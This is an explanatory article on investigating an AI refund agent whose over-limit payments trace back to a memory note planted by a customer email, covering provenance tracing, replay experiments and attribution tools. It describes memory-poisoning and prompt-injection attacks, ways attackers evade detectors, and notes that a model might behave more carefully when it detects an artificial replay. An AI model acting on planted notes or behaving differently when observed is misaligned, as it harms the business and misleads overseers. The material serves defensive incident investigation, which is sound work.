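Over-limit refunds rose on 9 September, the day the new model went into service, but nine of the 14 that day came from sessions that had read note 412. To find out where the note came from, the retailer's staff have to trace a refund back from the payment to the model call, then to the call's inputs and their sources. A method for this kind of tracing has existed in computer security since 2003.

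### Walking backwards through a log

That year, two researchers at the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool that traces a break-in on a Linux computer from a sign of damage back to how the intruder got in. BackTracker logs events through which one program or file could affect another, such as a program reading a file or starting another program. After an alarm, it works backward through the log from the latest event to the earliest.

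1. Start a graph with the damaged file and the time when somebody knew it was damaged.
2. Take the next earlier event. If it affected something in the graph before the time noted there, add the program or file behind the event and note the event's time beside it.
3. Repeat until the start of the log.

The result is a provenance graph, in which each arrow runs from a source to something it could have affected. Timestamps rule out many arrows. If a program wrote the damaged file at 11:04 and first read a second file at 11:05, the second file cannot have contributed to the damage.

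The researchers tested BackTracker on a deliberately vulnerable computer. On a day with two break-ins, the log covered about 155,000 objects and 1.2 million events. Starting from an altered login program, BackTracker narrowed the log to 5,281 objects, and filters cut these to 24, including the web server through which the intruder had entered. Starting from a suspicious running program, BackTracker produced a separate graph of the other break-in.

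Filters can also remove the link that matters. Every command shell on the computer read the same history file, so each shell session depended on all the earlier ones. The researchers left that file out because it cluttered the graph, although the links through it were real.

### Too many possible links

Backward tracing works poorly on a program that runs for a long time and reads many things. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an attack on a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious program. Tracing that program backwards led to the web browser, which had 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. Timing could not identify the malicious connection, because the browser saves files with a delay, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit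 to the malicious page and the appearance of the file.

To fix this, they split a program's run into units, each covering one pass through the program's main loop and usually one request. In this case, the number of links fell from 354 to 23. Across three staged attacks, the graphs were on average 41 times smaller.

An agent's run is divided into sessions and model calls, so the lamp refund doesn't necessarily depend on the other 141 sessions that started that day. But the division stops at the model call, because the model reads the whole assembled context and any word of its output may depend on any of the 6,200 tokens.

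Memory adds many more possible causes to check. Suppose the agent reads three notes in each session, and it wrote each of those in an earlier session where it also read three. Going back five steps reaches up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 of the roughly 500 notes in the refund agent's memory. Lineage tags like MemLineage's can rule out some of these notes, if their estimates of influence are right.

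*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) explains why ordinary tools for tracking data through software fail on agents. The model may reword a source completely, the source may change what the agent does without any of its text appearing in the action, or it may come from a session that ended days ago. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, compares an action with each possible source by looking for a unique marker, shared wording, and similar meaning, both overall and in any single passage. If nothing matches, a second model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

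On 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real link from source to action, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the links, and 92 percent of the links it reported were real. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so accuracy on a company's own logs could be lower. The second model's answer is only a prediction, so an investigator should check it by running the agent again.

The lamp refund shows why comparing text is not enough. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a graph that links each argument of a tool call to its source. The refund tool's arguments, order 58213 and $140, came from the customer's message and the order record. Note 412 supplied neither, because it could affect only whether the agent paid. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a tool that matches each sentence of an agent's output with the most similar passage in its inputs. That tool could probably link the note to the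 agent's written reasoning, "The refund is pre-approved", but only because the agent happened to write that sentence. Staff therefore have to trace everything in the context, including items whose text does not appear in the action.

### Origin: from the log to the line of code

An investigator may also need to know which part of the software let the harmful content in. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) built a tool called Origin, described in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, to find this "compromise entry point", the function call that first brought malicious content into an application. They identify the call by its name, source file and line number. Their term therefore refers to a place in the code, whereas the retailer's problem entered through a particular email.

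Trajectory logs are hard to match to code because the two describe an application at different levels. A log might contain "Starting research for query", while the code contains thousands of function calls, most with names that don't reveal their purpose.

In the main example, a user of GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, complains that a report on Nvidia's stock price contains false information. The model may have made it up, or it may have come from a web page or the user's own documents. The log is enough to rule out the model and the web pages. But the source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and discarding code that the log shows never ran still leaves 1,518. Checking them all would take more than four hours, even at ten seconds each.

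Origin narrows the search in five steps.

1. The developers label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. A language model drafts the labels and a person checks them. GPT-Researcher needed 41 labels for 607 functions.
2. Origin follows the data returned by every call through the code and builds a graph of where it can go.
3. It sorts the functions into groups according to whether they receive requests, plan and act, recall stored material or assemble prompts. Functions that do none of these go into a fifth group.
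4. The analyst asks a question about whole groups, such as whether stored material can reach a prompt and whether the prompt can then affect an action. Origin returns only the part of the graph that fits.
5. The analyst picks a likely start and end point there, and Origin lists the possible paths between them.

For the false stock report, step 4 returned 135 functions. The analyst chose the function that loads local documents as the start point and the one that writes the PDF as the end point. Origin found four paths between them, and one matched the attack.

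Cai, Kim and Liu tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications. The analyst identified the correct entry point every time. The last column shows how much of the full graph remained after step 4, with two figures for attacks that had two phases.

| Application | What the attacker used | Entry point | Graph left to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Web page | Fetching a search result | 36% |
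| GPT-Researcher | Stored document | Loading the document | 30% |
| Quivr, a chat assistant | Chat message saved to memory | Receiving the message | 8% and 6% |
| Quivr | Uploaded file | Receiving the upload | 16% and 11% |
| Quivr | Web page saved to the knowledge base | Fetching the page | 19% and 6% |
| aider, a coding assistant | Code file | Reading the file | 34% |
| MetaGPT, a team of coding agents | Specification file | Reading the file | 20% |
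| SWE-agent, a coding agent | GitHub issue | Fetching the issue | 10% |

Three existing code-analysis tools did much worse, even though the researchers gave them the correct entry point and asked only for evidence of the path. Two failed on all eight attacks, and the third succeeded on one. Eight attacks is a small sample, though, and Origin made errors when it sorted functions into groups, with precision and recall between 70 and 88 percent.

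Origin also finds the route by which harmful content entered the agent, which may not be enough to identify the item itself or the date it arrived. The analyst learns that the false stock information came through the document loader, but can name the poisoned file only if the application logged which file it loaded. If it didn't, the developers at least learn where to add that log entry.

Origin's most important limit is that it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of steps. It excludes agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, in which the model chooses the next step while running. In such an agent, almost any tool's result can enter the context and almost any tool call can follow, so the code does not show which route the content took. SWE-agent's model also chooses tools in a loop, but Origin could handle that attack because the code fetches the GitHub issue before the loop and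 applies the finished patch after it.

The refund agent chooses its own tools, so its staff need a record of what happened during the run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends linking each tool call's sources, arguments and output to the later steps that used the output. Staff can then trace the path the content took instead of checking every path the code allows.

### Poison and harm in separate sessions

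Memory poisoning involves two events, a write in one session and a read in another. In the Quivr memory attack, the attacker sent a crafted chat message, which Quivr saved. In a later chat, the user asked about Nvidia's stock price and received the attacker's misinformation.

The analyst traced the bad answer back to a function that reads past conversations from a database table called chat_history. The harmful session's log went no further back, because that session had only read the poisoned text. The log would look the same whether the attacker or the user had typed the text or someone had edited the database. The analyst thought direct editing unlikely, since it would have required access credentials and detailed knowledge of the database. The analyst then searched for code that writes to the same table and found the function that receives chat messages, which was connected to the first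 function only by the table's name.

Poisoned input can pass through more than one store before it causes harm. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes an attack in which an email becomes a memory note, which later leads to a scheduled job. The job can run when neither the attacker nor the owner is present. An investigator who traces the harmful action to the job and stops there will miss both the note and the email.

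Entries derived from a poisoned entry cause a similar problem. A derived entry leads back to a session in which the agent may have read nothing from outside, so the investigator has to go back at least one more session. In their MemoryDojo benchmark, Yang and colleagues count sessions that retrieve an original poisoned entry separately from those that retrieve only derived entries. In Memora, one of the memory systems they examine, retrieving a fact can also bring in a linked record of an earlier session. A log that lists only the fact can omit the record that contained the poison.

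The memory log also has to cover every way an agent can write to memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study that identified four: explicit requests to save something, standing instructions to save certain things, compaction, and turning past experience into a reusable procedure. A harness that logs only calls to a "save" tool could miss the other three.

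### When reading memory leaves no trace

The refund agent's harness searches memory automatically before each call, so the agent reads notes without making a tool call. If staff had only a log of tool calls, they would see no sign of note 412 in the lamp refund. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) measured how much this design hides. Leong has heavily revised the study since it first appeared in June 2026.

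The attacks in these tests gave an agent a false rule that redirected its emails or shared documents to an attacker. When the agent could get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, a memory call preceded the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks, which Leong acknowledges is close to true by definition. When the harness put the false rule into the context, attacks still succeeded without a memory call. In one test, the false rule was written and read without tool calls, and two detection rules that look for memory activity before a send caught none of the 53 successful attacks.

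Even a visible memory call can mislead an investigator. In another test, the rule reached the agent through its context, but in 12 of 40 successful attacks the agent also looked up harmless facts before sending the email. An investigator who could see only the order of the tool calls would naturally blame those lookups.

An earlier version of the study recommended flagging every session with a memory call followed by a send, as a first filter for attacks. The revised version withdraws that advice because the same pattern occurs in ordinary sessions, such as when an agent looks up a deadline and emails a colleague about it. In 4,160 ordinary sessions across 13 models, the filter flagged 25 percent of sessions when looking up facts was optional and 58 percent when it was mandatory. If 1 percent of sessions were attacks, at least 96 percent of the alarms would be false.

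Checking for recipients outside the company did not fix this. The recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts, and the two checks combined still flagged 45 percent of them.

Memory-read records are much more useful after an alarm, when staff already know which refund was wrong and only need to find its sources. The blind spot disappears if the harness logs its own memory searches, as the retailer's does.

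### How long a planted note lies dormant

A planted note causes harm only after the agent retrieves it and acts on it. If the agent retrieves the note in a share *q* of sessions and carries out the harmful action in a share *r* of those, the first harmful action comes after about 1/(*qr*) sessions on average.

The wait for retrieval depends on the type of memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes text in emails, documents or calendars, which stays inactive until a search finds it, from memories that an application loads into every session. ChatGPT's memories and Gemini's "saved information" are of the second type, for which *q* is 1.

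The share *r* varies widely. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, after retrieving the planted memory, agents took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of cases in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Leong found much larger differences between tasks. In 360 trials, the harness always gave GPT-4.1 a poisoned example of past work, usually as the closest match.

| Task | Trials in which the agent followed the poisoned example |
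|---|---|
| Meeting follow-up | 60 of 60 |
| Incident report | 58 of 60 |
| Budget or expenses | 18 of 60 |
| Client deliverable | 3 of 60 |
| Project status | 2 of 60 |
| Compliance report | 0 of 60 |

An agent that mostly writes compliance reports could therefore read a poisoned note every day without harm, then follow it the first time it handles a meeting follow-up. A note may be the cause of a change even if the agent had read it many times before without harm.

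At the retailer, the second wait was the long one. By the end of 8 September, the agent had read note 412 about 150 times with no visible effect. From 9 September, *q* was 0.08 and *r*, with the normal refund rate subtracted, was about 0.38. The formula gives about 33 sessions for these values, so the first extra refund would likely come within about three hours of the update.

The researchers in these studies chose how long each attack stayed dormant, so the studies don't show how long real attacks typically do. In Cai, Wen and Tang's example, the harmful read comes three days after the write, and one of the Quivr attacks has a gap of "days". An investigator should therefore get a note's age from the memory journal instead of searching back a standard number of days.

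### Chains across agents and companies

In the MetaGPT attack, an architect agent wrote a specification and an engineer agent wrote code from it. The attacker altered the specification file between the two steps. Origin correctly identified the engineer's reading of the file as the entry point, but the engineer's log alone would not show that the architect had written something different. If the architect's harness had saved a hash of the file, comparing it with a hash of the version the engineer read would have revealed the alteration.

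Within one company, every harness can attach the same tracking number to a task as it passes from agent to agent, but the numbers usually don't match across companies. Suppose another firm's shopping assistant sent the customer's email of 2 September. That firm has its own session number for the task, the email has a message ID, and the retailer's harness assigns a new session number when the email arrives. Staff can connect the two sessions only if both companies kept the message ID or the email itself.

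Matching by time is unreliable. The retailer receives a request about every five minutes, so if the two companies' clocks may differ by two minutes in either direction, the four-minute window contains 0.8 unrelated requests on average. A hash of the email's text would confirm the match, provided no mail system had added a footer or changed the line breaks.

A trail can also include steps that no log records. The BackTracker paper gives the example of an intruder who steals a password and logs in with it later. The tool can trace the damage back to that login, but no recorded event connects the login to the theft.

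When a source identifier matches nothing in its graph, *Agent-Sentry* labels the source "unknown" and treats it as hostile. That is a sensible rule for blocking payments, but an investigator should record the source as unknown without assuming it is hostile. The shopping assistant might have picked up the false approval from a web page, in which case neither the customer nor the other firm intended any harm. Finding that page would require the other firm's logs, which it may have no duty to share. The retailer can still repair its own agent, because the claim entered its system through the email.

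### The lamp refund, traced backwards

The retailer's staff begin with the $140 refund of 17 September and take one link at a time.

1. The payment company's ledger entry matches a tool call in the agent's 142nd session that day.
2. Staff search the context of the model call behind it for anything that could pass as approval. The customer asks for the money back without mentioning approval, and the order and the policy contain none. Only note 412 does.
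3. The memory journal shows that the harness added note 412 at 15:06 UTC on 2 September, during that day's 188th session.
4. In that session the agent read no earlier notes. Its context included a customer's email with the false statement that a refund for a damaged item was "pre-approved".
5. The mail server received the email from an outside address at 15:01. The retailer's own records go no further back.

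The entry point was therefore the email, at 15:01 on 2 September. The same model call also leads back to the edited tool description and the new model, and the trace cannot separate their effects from the note's.

Staff should also trace other refunds. The BackTracker paper suggests starting from several signs of damage and keeping only what their graphs have in common. For the 14 over-limit refunds of 9 September, that rule would discard note 412, because five of the sessions never read it. The agent was already issuing about six such refunds a day in August, so those five are probably ordinary errors. It is better to compare how often sessions read the note. Of the sessions with over-limit refunds, 64 percent had read it, compared with 8 percent of all sessions.

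Once staff have the note's number, they can also search for later sessions that read it. About 430 sessions read note 412 between 2 and 20 September. If the agent wrote to memory in 3 percent of them, its usual rate, about 13 later notes may repeat the false claim, and these would remain if staff deleted only note 412.

### The same refund without memory-write logs

Now suppose the harness logged everything except memory writes, so there is no journal, no source beside each note and no entry number in the run manifests. Steps 1 and 2 still lead from the refund to note 412, but step 3 fails because no record shows when the note appeared or which session wrote it.

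Staff can still estimate when the note was written from when it was read. Suppose the first session to read it began at 15:50 on 2 September. The agent normally retrieves the note about once an hour, so if retrievals happen at random times, the chance that it went unread for more than three hours is *e*⁻³, or 5 percent. The harness therefore probably wrote it between 12:50 and 15:50. About 38 sessions fall in that period, which is few enough for staff to read every saved context. One of them contains the email.

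The email is then the probable source, but the records no longer prove it. An employee could have typed the note into the memory store that afternoon, or the agent could have taken the claim from a different customer who used similar words. The match would be even weaker if the harness had reworded the email when it wrote the note.

If session logs were kept for only 14 days, the email would be gone too, and staff could trace the change back no further than note 412. They could report that the note was already in memory on 6 September, before the model update and the edited tool description, but not whether the claim came from a customer, an employee or the agent itself.

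## Testing which cause produced the change

The lamp refund traces back to a customer's email, and 64 percent of the over-limit refunds on 9 September came from sessions that had read note 412, which resulted from that email. This doesn't prove that the note caused those refunds. The agent retrieves the note when a customer reports a damaged item, so nearly all the sessions that read it are damage claims, and the new model might grant damage claims more readily even without the note. The live records aren't enough to rule this out, because they contain almost no damage claims that the new model handled without the note.

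Counts of successful attacks can mislead about their cause. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 9,199 runs from a safety benchmark in which an attack on an agent had succeeded. In 84.9 percent of them, the harmful text had arrived in a response from an outside service. This share is not evidence that services are more dangerous than local files, because the benchmark used a service to deliver the attack in 84.6 percent of the tasks they could classify. After they adjusted for the type of attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high through a service as through a local file, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

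A high relevance score isn't evidence of influence either. In the lamp refund, the refund policy scored 0.91 and note 412 scored 0.84. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents a search agent has retrieved and reruns the agent from that point. A document's apparent usefulness by itself did not predict how much the agent depended on it.

### Replay, step by step

Replay tests a suspected cause by running the agent again without it. The retailer's staff can do this in six steps.

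1. Select the sessions. Staff draw 50 at random from the 72 that read note 412 between 9 and 11 September, after the model update and before the edit to the tool description.
2. Rebuild the context of each session's first model call from the saved text, and check it against the saved hash.
3. Change one part, such as the note or the model version, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the agent in a sandbox. When it calls a tool or searches memory, return the recorded result. A fake refund tool logs the amount and replies that the refund went through.
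5. Count the runs that end in a refund above $100 without staff approval, the same measure as in the live data.
6. Repeat this for every combination of suspects and compare the rates.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind when it removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains that keeping the earlier steps fixed is better than rerunning the whole task, because a full rerun costs more and may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

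Sometimes the agent requests data that the original session never looked up, so the record has no result to return. Staff can let the agent query a copy of that day's order data, or exclude the run and report how many runs they excluded. Replaying customers' messages poses a similar problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's recorded messages, which works only while those messages still make sense as responses to the model's new replies.

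Deleting the note also shortens the context, which alone could affect the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list a "placebo", harmless text of the same length, among their standard manipulations. In the runs without note 412, staff therefore replaced it with a neutral note, such as one about a customer who prefers email to phone calls.

Each condition needs many runs because an agent often does better on a second try even when nothing has been fixed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. The researchers restored failed runs to a random step and had the agent repeat its own action there. With no correction, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded, so a useless repair tested once would have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time.

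### The refund agent in four conditions

Staff replay each of the 50 sessions once in each of the four conditions, for a total of 200 runs. At about 35,000 input tokens per run, the replays use about 7 million input tokens, which cost about $21 at an assumed $3 per million.

| Model | Neutral note | Note 412 |
|---|---|---|
| August version | 1 over-limit refund in 50 | 2 in 50 |
| Version of 9 September | 1 in 50 | 20 in 50 |

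The objection about damage claims doesn't hold, because the new model is no more generous about damaged goods in general than the old one. When the note is absent, both models pay out above the limit in 2 percent of these sessions (bottom left cell).

With the note present, the old model issued refunds in 2 of 50 runs (4 percent) and the new one in 20 of 50 (40 percent). If the two versions behaved alike, a split this uneven would occur about once in 60,000 such experiments. The difference between 1 and 2 refunds could easily be chance. Two refunds in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 14 percent, so replay alone can't rule out a small effect of the note on the August model. The week of harmless reads before the update makes a large effect unlikely.

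The note adds 2 points to the rate on the old model and 38 on the new one. The 36-point difference is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both the note and the update are present (95 percent interval about 20 to 52 points). The change therefore needed both. The note entered on 2 September but had no noticeable effect until the update on 9 September, so 2 September is the entry date and 9 September is the onset.

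### What testing one thing at a time would have missed

Investigators often change one thing and see whether the problem appears or disappears. Here the answer would have depended on where they started.

| Starting point | Single change | Over-limit refunds | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no note | Add the note | From 1 to 2 | The note is harmless |
| Old model, no note | Update the model | 1 both times | The update is harmless |
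| New model with the note | Remove the note | From 20 to 1 | The note is the cause |
| New model with the note | Restore the old model | From 20 to 2 | The update is the cause |

A provider that tested its new model on clean data would truthfully report no problem, and a security team that tested the August model with the planted note would also find no problem.

The opposite pattern occurs when either of two causes is enough to produce the change. Suppose a context contained both note 412 and a later note that repeated its claim. If staff removed only one, the refunds would continue because of the other, so neither would appear to be the cause. Staff have to remove such notes together as well as separately.

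Testing every combination of three suspected causes takes eight conditions, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024, so it helps to shorten the list first using the dates and the trace. Replay can also show whether the edited tool description made things worse after 12 September. Distinguishing a rate of 40 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 380 replays with each wording, which can be run in a sandbox in an afternoon. In live traffic, with 24 suitable sessions a day, it would take 16 days on each side of the edit.

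Some methods reduce a joint effect to one number per cause. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have arrived. The note adds 2 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, an average of 20. The update adds 0 or 36, an average of 18. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 38 points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates such values for the steps of an agent's run, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that its validation covers only two synthetic models. Staff should also report the four rates, because the near-even split doesn't show that neither factor did much alone, which is the most useful fact about this case.

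### What "the cause" means for blame and repair

The replays show what would have happened under other conditions, but not who was at fault. The customer's false statement caused no harm for a week, and the provider's update would have caused none without it. The retailer let a customer's claim become a note, requested the "latest" model instead of a dated version, and set no limit on the refund tool. How much blame each party deserves depends on what it intended, what it could have foreseen and what its contracts required.

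Repair is simpler because removing either part of a joint cause stops the effect. Going back to the August model would work until the provider retires it. The other option, deleting note 412 and any later notes that repeat it, would work until another customer makes the same claim.

A better repair may be to change something that had stayed the same. If the refund tool refused any payment above $100 without an approval on file, the note could not produce an over-limit refund on either model, and the ordinary 2 percent would stop too. Comparing run manifests would not have revealed the missing limit, because it was missing in August as well. Canale and Soulis similarly note of their benchmark that an effective intervention may coincide with the earliest cause of a failure but need not.

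Before putting a repair into service, staff can test it by replaying the same 50 sessions. One possible repair is to label the note as a customer's unverified claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematical and logical reasoning in which researchers attributed a wrong claim either to the model's own thinking or to a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the identically worded claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to a user, a tool or memory. Staff can find out whether a label would work as well on note 412 only by replaying the sessions with it.

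### What breaks a replay

The refund agent runs at a temperature of 0.7, so its output is partly random. A fixed seed makes the random choices repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not prevent small numerical differences in the model's calculations.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced those differences mostly to other people's requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The order matters because a computer rounds after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two possible next words are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that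 word may differ.

The remedy is "batch-invariant" code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different completions with standard software and only one with batch-invariant code. However, *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed repeatable output cut a server's total throughput by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower batch-invariant code. *CoRun* (2026) tries to avoid much of this slowdown by padding and scheduling batches instead.

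The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes, but these don't always make results reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether such modes gave identical next-token scores when they varied the batch, split the prompt differently or reused stored calculations. Three of four configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Their own system, Vosti, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its scheduling and storage cannot affect the scores. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than either program's default mode.

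The retailer can't use any of this because the provider runs the model. Exact repetition would help staff reproduce the lamp refund itself, but they don't need it to compare rates. Even with it, they would still need many different seeds to estimate a rate.

A saved state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored each one several times and ran a fixed script with no language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5 percent tool failure rate, and in 20 at a 20 percent rate, because the snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. When that position was also restored, all 24 matched. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, nor would comparing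 final outcomes, which were the same throughout.

Every replay experiment therefore needs an unedited condition to compare with the live record. For the refund agent, this is the new model with note 412. It gave 40 percent in replay, the same as in live sessions after the update.

Live tools are harder to control when an agent does more than look up orders. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tried to replay 94 real runs of coding agents, and 70 replayed exactly. The others typically stopped matching the originals around step 17, when a command printed something that varies, such as a random token. The researchers dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would have tested a different history.

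A provider may also retire a model before anyone has tested it. Without the August version, staff could fill only the bottom row of the table. They would know that the note mattered on the new model, but could not show by experiment that the update mattered too. The responses they saved from the August version would help only if the recorded calls included the note.

Finally, a replay can look artificial. The context may be dated 9 September while a tool returns a date in October, or the fake refund tool may issue the same receipt number every time. A model that detects this might follow its rules more carefully than it does with real customers. The unedited condition can also help reveal this problem. If it had produced 2 over-limit refunds instead of 20, staff would have needed to find out how the sandbox differed from deployment before trusting the results in any other cell.

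### Scoring which text drove an output

Replay is slow when a context contains hundreds of passages and nobody suspects a particular one. Attribution methods score each passage by its influence on the output, so an investigator knows which to test first.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights. As a model produces each token, it assigns every earlier token a weight that reflects how much that earlier token feeds into the calculation.

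1. Split the context into passages, for example of 100 words each.
2. Run the instruction, the context and the actual output through the model, and average the attention that each context token receives from the output.
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest tokens. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as periods, and averaging over all of them would bury the signal.
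4. Repeat this with 30 random selections of 40 percent of the passages, and combine the scores.

The last step deals with duplicates. If several planted passages push towards the same output, they split the attention between them and each looks less important. A random selection will often contain fewer of them. In symbols, the final score of passage *t* is

*α*ₜ = (1/*B*) Σ *e*(*C*ᵦ, *t*)

where *B* is the number of selections, *e* is the score from step 3, and the sum covers the selections *C*ᵦ that include the passage.

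The table shows what share of the five passages each method returned had been planted, and how many seconds the method took per case. All results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | False documents | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 95%, 8 s | 99%, 22 s |
| TracLLM, which removes passages in many combinations | 80%, 135 s | 94%, 404 s |
| Removing one passage at a time | 27%, 27 s | 17%, 192 s |
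| Asking the model to cite its sources | 68%, 1 s | 22%, 2 s |
| RAGOrigin (2026) | 97%, 4 s | 99%, 9 s |

Removing one passage at a time worked poorly because each context contained several planted passages, and any of the others could still cause the output.

In a test closer to the retailer's problem, the researchers planted three malicious entries in the memory of an agent that works with health records and retrieves 50 entries per request. In the main version of the attack, AttnTrace's five top-ranked entries always included all three malicious ones. Removing those five entries cut the attack's success rate from 93 percent to 3 percent. The 3 percent figure comes from a replay with a component removed, so it is stronger evidence than AttnTrace's scores.

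Commercial providers don't reveal attention weights, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in to analyze other models' outputs. For GPT-5, the stand-in found 92 percent of the hidden instructions, and removing the five passages it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 60 percent to zero. The retailer could do the same with its saved contexts.

RAGOrigin, a newer method for systems that retrieve documents, matched AttnTrace on ordinary attacks and was faster. But when the attacker split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them, only about a third of RAGOrigin's picks were correct, compared with about 80 percent for AttnTrace, because RAGOrigin scores each text separately. PromptLocate, another method from 2026, looks for injected instructions directly. On long contexts, it flagged an average of 1,173 tokens per case, of which 1,093 were clean. Wang and colleagues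 ran all these comparisons themselves, on attacks with fairly blatant wording, whereas note 412 is a plausible sentence with no command in it.

AttnTrace also returns its five passages whether or not anything is wrong. It might well have ranked note 412 first for the lamp refund, but because it scores only the context, it could not have shown that the same note had been harmless on the August model.

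### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

Related research uses language models to read the log of a failed run and identify the step where it went wrong. In the Who&When benchmark (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), several agents work on a task together, and the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method in 2025 identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time.

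Scores have risen since. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five later commercial models, but not the newest, such as GPT-6 Astra. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short runs: agent, step | Long runs: agent, step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65%, 52% | 68%, 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62%, 51% | 57%, 25% |
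| Claude Opus 5 | 67%, 51% | 82%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62%, 46% | 79%, 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57%, 43% | 68%, 29% |

The percentages imply only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. But even the best of these models picked the wrong step in about half of the short runs and three fifths of the long ones. *VERSE* (2026) similarly reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

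The labels themselves are questionable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that a rule of always naming the last step matched the labels 67 to 96 percent of the time. In the paper's own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up and the label was placed near the end by convention. On the confirmed failures, the rule did barely better than chance.

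Newer benchmarks use replay to get firmer answers. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so the faulty step is known. In ReplayRCA, a model reads a failed run and proposes a different action at one step. The software restores the run to that step, substitutes the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the agent repeats its own action there.

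Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with 51 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 43, and Claude Fable 5.1, run at less than its full reasoning effort, scored 36. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favored but ranked eighth at repairing the runs, which suggests that agreement among models is a poor substitute for testing the repair.

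One failure involved a late delivery, several refunds and a faulty email to the customer. Nine models each proposed a better email to replace the faulty one. With each replacement, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when it sent the original email again. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. With that change, the agent succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five without it.

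These methods suit a single run that went wrong. In the lamp refund, the faulty step is obvious, since the agent paid $140 without approval. But staff need to know why such payments became common in September, so they have to compare versions.

### Asking the agent why it acted

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the copy of the agent in the sandbox has no memory of the lamp refund. If staff ask it about the refund, it can answer only from the log they show it, from its notes or by guessing.

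The AttnTrace experiments give some idea of how accurate such answers are, because one method they tested was asking the model which passages supported its output. When the attack used false documents, 61–74 percent of the passages Llama 3.1 8B cited were planted, as were 86–92 percent of those Qwen 2 7B cited. When the attack used hidden instructions, the figures fell to 21–25 percent for Llama and 11–16 percent for Qwen. These models could often identify a false fact they had relied on, but seldom an instruction they had followed. Both models are small and old, and current ones may do better. An attacker can also plant an instruction telling the model to cite something else.

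A model may also have information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small open models while the models read failed runs. Qwen 2.5 1.5B named the right step in at most 21 percent of the short runs, while a probe on its activity found it in 44 percent. Some of the gap arises because the probe, unlike the model, learned from labeled examples. The test also concerned other agents' mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a model explains its own.

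An agent's explanation is still an easy way to find possible causes to test, as its written reasoning was for the lamp refund. But the September model's explanation could not have revealed that the update also mattered, because nothing in that model's context showed how the August model would have answered.

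## Using AI models to read the records: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations

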